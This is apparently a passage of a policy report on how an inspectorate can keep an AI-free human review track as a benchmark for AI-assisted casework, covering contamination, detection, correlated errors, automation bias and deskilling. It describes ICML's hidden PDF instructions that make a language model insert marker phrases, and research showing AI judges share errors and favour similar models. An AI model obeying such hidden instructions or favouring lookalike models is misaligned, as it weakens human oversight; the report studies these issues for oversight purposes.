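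The director can also adapt the stopping rule. In a normal year, 2.2% of cleared cases contain a missed serious breach, and she wants strong evidence that the rate is below 4%. She starts with a score of 1 and has people review randomly drawn cleared cases without AI. She multiplies the score by 1.019 each time they find nothing and by 0.55 each time they find a missed breach, and she accepts the year's work if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 4% or more, she has at most a 5% chance of accepting it. In a normal year she needs about 600 cases on average, which takes nearly four full-time reviewers.

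Escalation is harder than in an election. Reviewing all 18,400 cleared cases without AI would take 184,000 hours, more than two years of the whole office's time, so the director has to choose a smaller response in advance, such as suspending the AI for the type of case where the missed breaches occurred and re-reviewing those cases. Her rule limits the chance of approving bad work but, unlike a full hand count, does not correct all of it. The uncorrected errors also matter more than in an election, because each missed breach can injure someone even if the overall rate is acceptable, while a few misread ballots do no harm if the right candidate still wins.

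The greatest difficulty is that case reviews often lack a single agreed answer. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct interpretation, and officials can write rules for the few doubtful marks. But two competent inspectors may disagree about whether a breach is serious. If unaided reviewers report such disputed breaches in another 2% of cleared cases, the apparent error rate rises from 2.2% to 4.2%, and the director will probably have to escalate even though the AI is working as usual.

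She can avoid this by applying the strict limit only to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a permit had expired, a payment matches the bank statement or the file contains a required laboratory test. For questions of judgement, a panel could decide the disputed cases, but the limit would then apply to disagreement with the panel, and the panel may be wrong.

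## Keeping AI out of the AI-free track

Shielding an unaided reviewer from AI is harder than keeping a scanner's result from people who recount ballots by hand, because much of the reviewer's office software includes AI, and AI may already have shaped the file under review. Contamination, the entry of AI output into work that an office intends to keep free of AI, tends to make the AI-assisted and AI-free tracks look alike, so it can hide the errors that the AI-free benchmark should reveal.

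The inspectorate needs a hold-out of about 450 cases to detect the difference between finding breaches in 10% of cases without AI and in 6% with it. In 2026, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers at a large scientific conference admitted breaking a ban on AI. If the same share of the inspectorate's supposedly unaided cases had AI help and turned out like other AI-assisted cases, the gap would shrink from 4 points to 3.1, and the inspectorate would need about 690 cases. If half the cases had AI help, it would need about 1,500.

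### How AI gets in

The most obvious way for AI to enter an AI-free track is through a reviewer who quietly asks a chatbot. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved. KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools. Neither figure measures whether people use AI when their employer asks them to do a particular case without it.

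A reviewer can also use AI without meaning to. A search engine may put an AI-written answer above its results, a transcription program may get a witness's words wrong, and an email program may show a summary of a long exchange.

A case file may contain AI output before the reviewer opens it. In an inspectorate, intake software might have summarized a complaint, translated a letter or attached a risk score, and last year's inspection report may have come from an AI-assisted review. A reviewer who starts from these documents can miss what they leave out, even if her own computer has no AI on it.

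Firms may use AI to write what they submit. Scientists already do. Emi (2025) estimates in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that AI wrote more than half the text in 9% of the papers submitted to one conference. Another conference, ICML, gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline, so AI had influenced many papers before any reviewer saw them.

Finally, AI-assisted work may shape how reviewers judge cases without AI. If the inspectorate rotates 320 unaided cases among 50 people, each person spends only 4% of the year working without AI. Reviewers may learn which problems the AI usually flags and look mainly for those, even when it is switched off.

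### Two policies at one conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the best-documented attempt to keep AI out of part of a review process. In 2026, it received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Reviewers under its conservative policy could not use large language models, except inadvertently through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Reviewers under its permissive policy could use these models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

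Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of papers in the main track. Any reviewer who was an author of such a paper had to be willing to follow the ban too (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Among the reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% accepted either. Each reviewer then worked under a single policy. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy worked under the ban (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

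To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see. These told the model to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in any review it wrote. A person checked every flagged review. The organisers calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was 1 in 10,000.

They found 795 violating reviews by 506 people, about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. The conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. (Its first announcement wrongly said that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers.)

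The organisers acknowledged that this method might catch only the most careless violations, in which someone uploads a paper to a language model and pastes the answer into the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the organisers, later reported an anonymous survey of reviewers. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey left out people the conference had already caught, and others who broke the rule may have been less willing to reply. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted a use that it prohibited. Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, time pressure or unclear rules.

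The conference also ran an experiment with reviewers who were willing to accept either policy, randomly assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. The two groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale across 940 papers that both groups reviewed. This could mean that AI hardly affects scores, or that too many reviewers in both groups used it for a difference to show.

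The experiment reveals less about AI's effect on scores if reviewers used AI despite the ban. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 48.2% of sampled reviews from the banned group as human-written, against 35.4% from the permissive group. If those labels accurately measure AI use, the ban changed AI use in only about 13 reviews in 100, so any effect of AI on scores would appear at about an eighth of its true size. Given the margin of error, AI could still have moved the scores it influenced by half a point. The survey suggests a much larger difference in use, 22.5% under the ban against 91.5% under the permissive policy. If those figures also held in the experiment, the effect of AI would be at most about a tenth of a point. An inspectorate that doesn't measure AI use in its AI-free track would face the same uncertainty when its two tracks agree.

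### Undeclared use elsewhere

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed reviewers to use language models in 2026 but required them to disclose it. Emi, whose company makes Pangram, estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews, or 15,899, and had contributed to more than half. He did not report how many reviewers had disclosed their use of AI.

The 21% is probably too high. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram on reviews that a model had expanded from a person's main points. Pangram labelled more than 90% of them as fully AI-generated. Some ICLR reviewers may therefore have formed their own opinions and used AI only to write them up. Doing this without disclosure would still break the conference's rules, but it would damage a benchmark less than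 letting AI judge the paper.

An early warning came from studies of paid online workers. In June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated, from only 46 summaries, that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform had used language models for 33% to 46% of them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger experiment on another platform, Prolific. Directly asking workers not to use these models, while also making text harder to copy, cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. Only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest evidence of use admitted it. However, among summaries that seemed human-written, those by workers who had received the request kept less of the essential information.

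Language model use varies greatly between groups. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) estimated from a mid-2025 survey of 250 people that fewer than 10% of workers on Prolific used language models, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Inspectors have professional duties and more to lose than anonymous workers earning a dollar or two, so an agency should measure its own rate rather than rely on these estimates.

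### False accusations

Detection software can wrongly flag honest reviewers. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on reviews written in 2017 or earlier and on versions that AI had polished or generated. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human-written reviews, while another commercial program, GPTZero, flagged 1% of them. When AI had only polished a human review, both programs labelled it AI-generated about 3% of the time. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate across 75,000 reviews would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations.

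If AI wrote 16 of the inspectorate's 320 unaided reports, a detector as accurate as GPTZero would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about three others, so about one in six of its flags would be wrong. Pangram's record is better, but Saha and colleagues note that the old reviews may have been in both programs' training data, so their real error rates could be higher.

Detectors examine wording, but the inspectorate needs to know whether a reviewer reached the finding herself. If she asks a chatbot what is wrong with a file and writes the answer in her own words, the case can no longer serve as a benchmark, yet a detector has little to find. It is more likely to flag a reviewer who reached her own finding and used AI only to tidy the prose, which does almost no harm.

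ICLR handled this risk by leaving the final judgement to people. It ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, when both labelled a review as entirely AI-generated. The chairs treated this as one sign of quality among others. An inspectorate can be even more lenient, because it needs an AI-free result more than it needs to identify who used AI. It can respond to a flag by giving the case to another unaided reviewer, and discipline reviewers only on stronger evidence.

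### Controls and what they cost

Separate computers prevent most accidental use of AI. The inspectorate's 320 cases take 3,200 hours a year, so five shared machines would probably be enough. They would have no AI software and could open only approved sites, such as company registers and legislation. Technicians would need to check them after each update, because suppliers add AI features to existing programs. Reviewers could still use AI on their phones. The office can also search the logs of its own AI system for the reference numbers of held-out cases. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, is logging every exchange between reviewers and a language model in a 2026 experiment, with the reviewers' consent. Such logs do not cover private accounts.

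Giving reviewers the original documents keeps AI summaries and risk scores out of their evidence. If a clerk takes half an hour to assemble each case file without AI material, the work takes 160 hours a year. Files in foreign languages take much longer because they need a human translator. This control does not stop reviewers from consulting AI themselves.

It takes a few minutes to seal the reviewer's first finding before she sees any AI output or hears from the other track. The seal shows when she reached the finding, but it doesn't show how she reached it.

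On a declaration form, the reviewer lists the tools she used on each case and any AI answer she saw by accident. Sealing and declaring together might take 10 minutes a case, or 53 hours a year. The director should not treat a clean form as proof that no AI was used, since only about a third of the people who had most clearly used AI in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment admitted it. Reviewers will probably answer more honestly if accidental exposure carries no penalty. An anonymous yearly survey can help estimate the overall rate of AI use and exposure, but it can't identify the affected cases, and with 50 reviewers the estimate will be rough.

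In a spot interview, a supervisor asks the reviewer to walk through a recent file, point to the decisive document and explain what she ruled out. Interviews on a random tenth of cases would take 64 hours a year if two people spent an hour on each. They can expose a reviewer who never read the file, but are less likely to expose one who took an idea from a chatbot and then checked it carefully. One reviewer told Kim and colleagues that people still own a review if they can defend every claim in it. That may be a reasonable standard for ordinary work, but a benchmark also requires the reviewer to find the problems herself.

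Apart from the computers, these controls take about 280 hours a year, or 9% of the time spent on the unaided cases. They will work badly if managers give reviewers a reason to cheat. Unaided cases take longer, so counting closed cases will make honest reviewers look slow unless each unaided case counts as two and a half ordinary ones.

### Which influences defeat the benchmark

No office can remove every trace of AI, so a practical test is whether an AI error about this particular case could have changed the reviewer's finding. If it could, and she had no independent way to notice the error, the case no longer serves as a benchmark.

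| AI influence | Effect on the benchmark | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer asks a chatbot about the case before sealing her finding | Defeats it | Give the case to another unaided reviewer |
| AI summary replaces the original documents | Defeats it | Start again from the originals |
| AI transcribes an interview | Defeats it if nobody checks the recording | Listen to the passages that matter and record the use |
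| Web search shows an AI answer about a general rule | Tolerable if she checks the rule itself | Record it |
| Firm writes its submission with AI | Tolerable, because both tracks must judge what the firm sent | Record it where known |
| AI-assisted work has shaped the reviewer's habits | Weakens it by an unknown amount | Record her experience and compare her results with those of people who use AI less |
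| AI corrects spelling after she seals her finding | None, if the sealed version counts | Tolerate it |

If a reviewer uses AI on a case in the AI-free track, the director should have the case reviewed again without AI rather than drop it. Reviewers under time pressure may be most tempted to use AI on long, difficult files, so dropping those cases would leave a sample that is easier than the real caseload. Redoing 16 of 320 reviews would take 160 hours.

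Some contamination will go undetected. If it affects 5% of cases, the hold-out needs about 490 cases instead of 450 to detect the 4-point gap, and at 10% it needs about 530. An office can allow for this with a slightly larger sample. If the anonymous survey suggests a rate closer to ICML's, the director should not take a small gap between the tracks as evidence that the AI is working well.

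## Comparing the tracks when both can make the same mistakes

Even if no AI output reaches the unaided reviewers, the two tracks can agree because both have missed the same breach. How often this happens depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If two reviewers each miss a share p of breaches and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p at 10%, 1% of breaches get past both reviewers if their errors are independent (r = 0), and 5.5% do if r = 0.5. Of the 2,000 serious breaches in the inspectorate's yearly caseload, 20 would get past both in the first case and 110 in the second.

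Rearranging the formula gives r·p + (1 − r)·p², the chance that both reviewers miss a breach if the second copies the first in a share r of cases and works independently in the rest. At r = 0.5, unaided reviewers would find only 45% of the breaches that AI-assisted review misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

Two reviewers' errors can be this strongly correlated even if they never communicate. Suppose one breach in ten is so well hidden that each reviewer has a 74% chance of missing it, and each has a 3% chance of missing any other breach. Each then misses about 10% of breaches overall, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

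### Programs that failed together

Engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against another, heavily tested program.

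Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. One program from Irvine failed 97 times, and a program from Virginia failed in 94 of the same cases, a correlation of about 0.5. Some students had made the same mistake of covering only one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

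Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, on too small a problem and with too little testing. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and that UCLA had not reported how often its programs failed together. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion. Their statistical point is right, because a vote fails when most programs fail at once, whatever faults cause the failures.

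Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs voting together, according to the reply. An AI-free track can likewise be useful when its errors overlap with the AI's, but an office that assumes the errors are independent will expect too much of it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption for software that must almost never fail. An inspectorate is better placed to measure the overlap, because its reviewers miss breaches often enough for the misses to be counted.

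### How alike are the errors of AI systems and people?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

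*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The paper also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher (51% against 41%) on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

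Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, the formula for joint misses gives nearly the same multiple, 7.4.

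An AI-free track depends instead on the correlation between people's errors and AI's, for which the evidence is thinner. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models make similar kinds of errors to people on reasoning tasks, but that does not mean they fail on the same cases. People do seem to err more independently of one another than models do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average error correlation of between 0.33 and 0.39 for nine AI models, while his estimates for people imply roughly 0.08 to 0.16. However, he counted any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error, and modelled the human panels from pooled answers. An inspectorate still has to measure how often its own reviewers and its own AI miss the same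 breach, because these studies do not show that.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. In AI-assisted review, it leads reviewers to repeat the AI's mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Readers followed many of the wrong suggestions, which cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product with so many errors might lose its users' trust.

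Other experiments reported lower rates, partly because they counted all assessments or trials, while the mammogram figures cover only the images with a wrong suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and used correct advice to fix their own mistake in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, and that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

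The effort of checking also affects whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. An inspector who doubts an AI summary may have to spend hours in the original file, so she has a much stronger reason than those participants to accept it.

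AI assistance can still make reviewers more accurate overall. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt collection cases from Los Angeles, where a court can rule for the creditor if the debtor does not respond. Half of the reviews used an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. In those reviews, the students' accuracy on the legal requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher, and they took about a quarter less time. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. An office does not have to give up AI assistance because of automation bias, but it should expect the errors that remain in AI-assisted work to resemble the AI's own.

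### Estimating what both tracks missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An office can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many breaches neither track found. Suppose the inspectorate double-reviews 1,000 cases, which would take it about three and a half years at 290 cases a year, and confirms these results:

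| | AI-assisted reviewer found it | AI-assisted reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided reviewer found it** | 50 | 50 |
| **Unaided reviewer missed it** | 10 | Unknown |

AI-assisted reviewers found 60 breaches, and unaided reviewers found 50 of those 60, or five-sixths. If unaided reviewers also found five-sixths of all breaches, then the 100 they found imply a total of 120:

100 × 60 / 50 = 120

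Together, the two tracks found 110 different breaches out of an estimated total of about 120, so both missed about 10. Chance alone could make the estimated total too high or too low by roughly 10.

This estimate assumes that the tracks' errors are independent. If some breaches are easier to find than others, the 60 that AI-assisted reviewers found will include too many easy ones. Unaided reviewers will do better on those 60 than on breaches in general, so five-sixths overstates their success rate and the estimate of 120 is too low. The next table shows how many breaches both tracks would have missed at different correlations, given the same observed results.

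| Correlation of misses | Missed by both | Total breaches | Share found by AI-assisted reviewers | Share found by unaided reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 120 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 126 | 47% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 42 | 152 | 39% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 143 | 253 | 24% | 39% |

The director cannot tell from the double reviews which row is correct, because every row fits the three numbers she has, so she should report 10 as a minimum. If the two tracks specialised in different kinds of breach, the correlation could be negative and the estimate too high, but hard cases usually make the correlation positive and the estimate too low. The US tax agency faces the same problem and adjusts its random audit results upwards for violations that auditors miss.

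Statisticians have looked for ways to do without the independence assumption. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses contradictions in AI models' answers to set a lower bound on their shared errors, without knowing the right answers. But the method misses mistakes that the models share and make consistently, because these produce no contradictions. Such errors are the hardest to notice, and an office needs cases with known answers to detect them.

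### Finding out who was right

The adjudicator, a third person who settles disagreements in a double review, should not know which track produced which finding, because she may defer to the AI-assisted one or distrust it. Both findings should have the same format and appear in random order. She should work from the original file, without AI. She should also receive some cases that both reviewers cleared. Otherwise she knows that every file contains a disputed breach, and nobody looks for breaches that both reviewers missed.

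Past decisions are an unreliable standard of correctness. Worledge and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 92 default judgment requests that the Los Angeles court had granted and found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Court lawyers had about four minutes for each case. To set a better standard, the researchers had three trained law students assess each case separately and took the majority view on each requirement. In the separate assessments, pairs of students agreed 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the requirement. The inspectorate's panel for disputed cases could work the same way, although three people with the same training can also make the same mistakes.

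Double review can also improve decisions in live cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice with a process in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Keeping the first two judgements separate made the combined decisions more accurate.

Later events reveal some of the breaches that both tracks missed. The office should check each accident, confirmed complaint and court ruling against its list of double-reviewed cases. If 15 breaches emerge in cases that both tracks cleared, the estimate of 10 was too low. If none emerge, the director has learned little, because many breaches never cause visible harm and others take years to do so.

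Planted cases give a faster answer. The office takes old files with a confirmed breach, changes the names and dates, and slips them into both tracks. Suppose that of 100 planted breaches, unaided reviewers miss 34, AI-assisted reviewers miss 61, and 28 are missed by both. If the tracks' misses were independent, both would miss only about 21 of the same breaches. If real breaches are as hard to find as planted ones, the 110 that the tracks found are 72% of the total, so there are about 153 in all and both tracks missed about 43. Allowing for chance in the planted sample, the number missed by both is probably between 27 and 67.

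The two reviews take 14 hours per file, so 100 planted files take 1,400 hours, nearly a full-time post, not counting preparation. Someone outside both tracks must keep the list and remove the files before anyone sends an enforcement letter. The planted breaches also need to resemble the ones reviewers miss. A set drawn only from routine inspections will be too easy, because it contains only breaches that somebody found that way. Breaches that came to light through accidents or whistleblowers are better material.

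The office can measure automation bias with a variation on this method. It gives AI-assisted reviewers a planted file whose AI summary leaves out the breach, and counts how often they still find the breach.

### Deciding in advance when to suspend the AI

Before she sees any results, the director should write down which ones would make her suspend the AI. A manager with a backlog will find reasons to explain away a bad result, and they may sound plausible because some bad results are due to chance.

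In a normal year, unaided reviewers find a breach that AI-assisted reviewers miss in about 3% of double-reviewed cases. After the supplier's bad update, the figure rises to 5%. The director could start with 290 double reviews and draw another 290 if adjudicators confirm at least 12 such breaches. She would suspend the AI if the total then reached 24. In a normal year, she would need the second batch about one time in six and would wrongly suspend the AI about one time in 20. After the bad update, she would suspend it nearly three times in four. A lower threshold would catch more bad updates but cause more false alarms.

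This rule applies only to breaches that unaided reviewers find, so a second rule is needed for planted cases, such as a full investigation if both tracks miss more than a third of them. A single missed breach that puts lives in immediate danger should also lead to suspending the AI for that type of case until someone can explain the miss.

The inspectorate can rarely suspend the AI for all cases, because its 50 reviewers can handle only 40% of the load without it. Suspending it for a type of case that makes up a tenth of the load would take 12,000 extra hours a year, or seven and a half posts. The rule should therefore specify which work will wait and what the supplier must show before the AI returns. For example, a repaired model might have to find the breaches that led to the suspension and do well on a fresh set of planted cases, since the supplier could tune it to pass the old ones.

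### Could several AI systems do the job more cheaply?

A second AI system can review a case in minutes, while an unaided reviewer takes 10 hours. Buying tools from three suppliers and comparing their findings might seem to give the inspectorate independent checks on every case for very little money.

Correlated errors greatly reduce what those checks are worth. Statisticians estimate the number of independent judges that a panel of k correlated judges is equivalent to as

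k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli's nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39 on one set of questions, were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, with a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

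Choosing more varied models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

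A second AI is still worth buying. If the two systems disagree, one of them must be wrong, and a person can look at that case first. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, and the office can measure how weak only by testing both systems on cases with trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of such cases for this purpose. For an inspectorate, those answers have to come from people, later events or planted breaches. A panel of AI systems therefore reduces the unaided work needed but does not replace it, and it gives reviewers no practice in doing that work.

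### When the AI is the better reviewer

A more serious objection is that human results become a poor standard for judging AI once AI does the work better, as it already does on some tasks. In the Los Angeles study, the AI assistant working alone was more accurate than unaided law students on all seven legal requirements, even though it used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. An office that treated the students' answers as correct would have marked the AI wrong in many cases where it was right.

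Forecasting is a useful precedent because people and AI systems answer the same questions, and their answers can later be checked against what happened. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where a negative number means that the professionals did better.

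| Period | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A second comparison points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records. (Wilson's results also bear on the case for more AI systems, since a team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the professionals, much worse than the team of the ten best.)

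The human benchmark kept working as the bots improved. Without it, Metaculus could have ranked the bots against each other but could not have shown that they had drawn level with professionals. The same comparison will show if the bots pull ahead, because events determine which forecasts were right, and neither side does its own marking. An inspectorate has to use blind adjudication, later outcomes and planted cases to determine who was right, and these work less well than events do in forecasting.

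A weaker reviewer can also expose a stronger one's mistakes, provided their errors differ. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers miss 10% of breaches and unaided reviewers miss 40%. If their errors are independent, the unaided reviewers will find 60% of what the AI-assisted reviewers miss. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will find only about 16%. Even mediocre unaided reviewers can reveal a sudden decline in the AI if their own performance stays steady.

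A year of double reviews may eventually turn up only one or two breaches that AI-assisted reviewers missed. This could mean that the AI has improved, or that it has stayed the same while the unaided reviewers have lost their skill. The director can use planted cases to find out which, because reviewers who are losing their skill will find fewer of the planted breaches each year. If the AI has improved, she could reasonably shrink the benchmark and keep only as much unaided work as the fallback needs.

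## Keeping reviewers able to work unaided

Planted cases can show the director that her reviewers find fewer breaches without AI than they used to, but only after they have lost the skill. To prevent the loss, she needs to know how quickly reviewers get worse and how much practice they need to maintain their skill. Researchers have some evidence on the first question but very little on the second.

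### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

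In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The two clinics with the highest detection rates also had the largest drops, possibly because they had been lucky in the first period. Differences in patients'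 age and sex do not explain the result, because adjusting for them hardly changed it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have failed to detect a change of almost half.

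A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
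|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors had up to two more years of practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss.

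The two studies may also have measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once people stop using AI. If so, the Polish result probably reflects attention more than skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively on a day without AI, and recover the habit after a few weeks without it.

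Rotation would put the inspectorate's reviewers in the same position as the Polish doctors, with a few unaided cases among many AI-assisted ones. Comparing the two kinds of case could make the AI look better than it is. After the Polish doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. A director who saw only those figures would conclude that the AI was helping, although the rate with AI was lower than the same doctors' rate before they had it, which was 28.4%. (Chance could account for either gap.) The inspectorate should therefore measure its reviewers' performance before they start using a new tool, and keep the result for later comparison.

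A before-and-after comparison still mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the quantity an office would want, the skilling effect. It is how well people decide without AI after a period of using it, minus how well they would have decided at the same moment if they had never used it. A negative value means that using AI has reduced their skill. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so measuring the effect requires a comparison group. An office about to buy a tool can create one by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams first and testing everyone without it a year later.

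There is hardly any direct evidence of skill loss yet. *Augmentation or erosion?* found it among clinicians in only one study, from Poland. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

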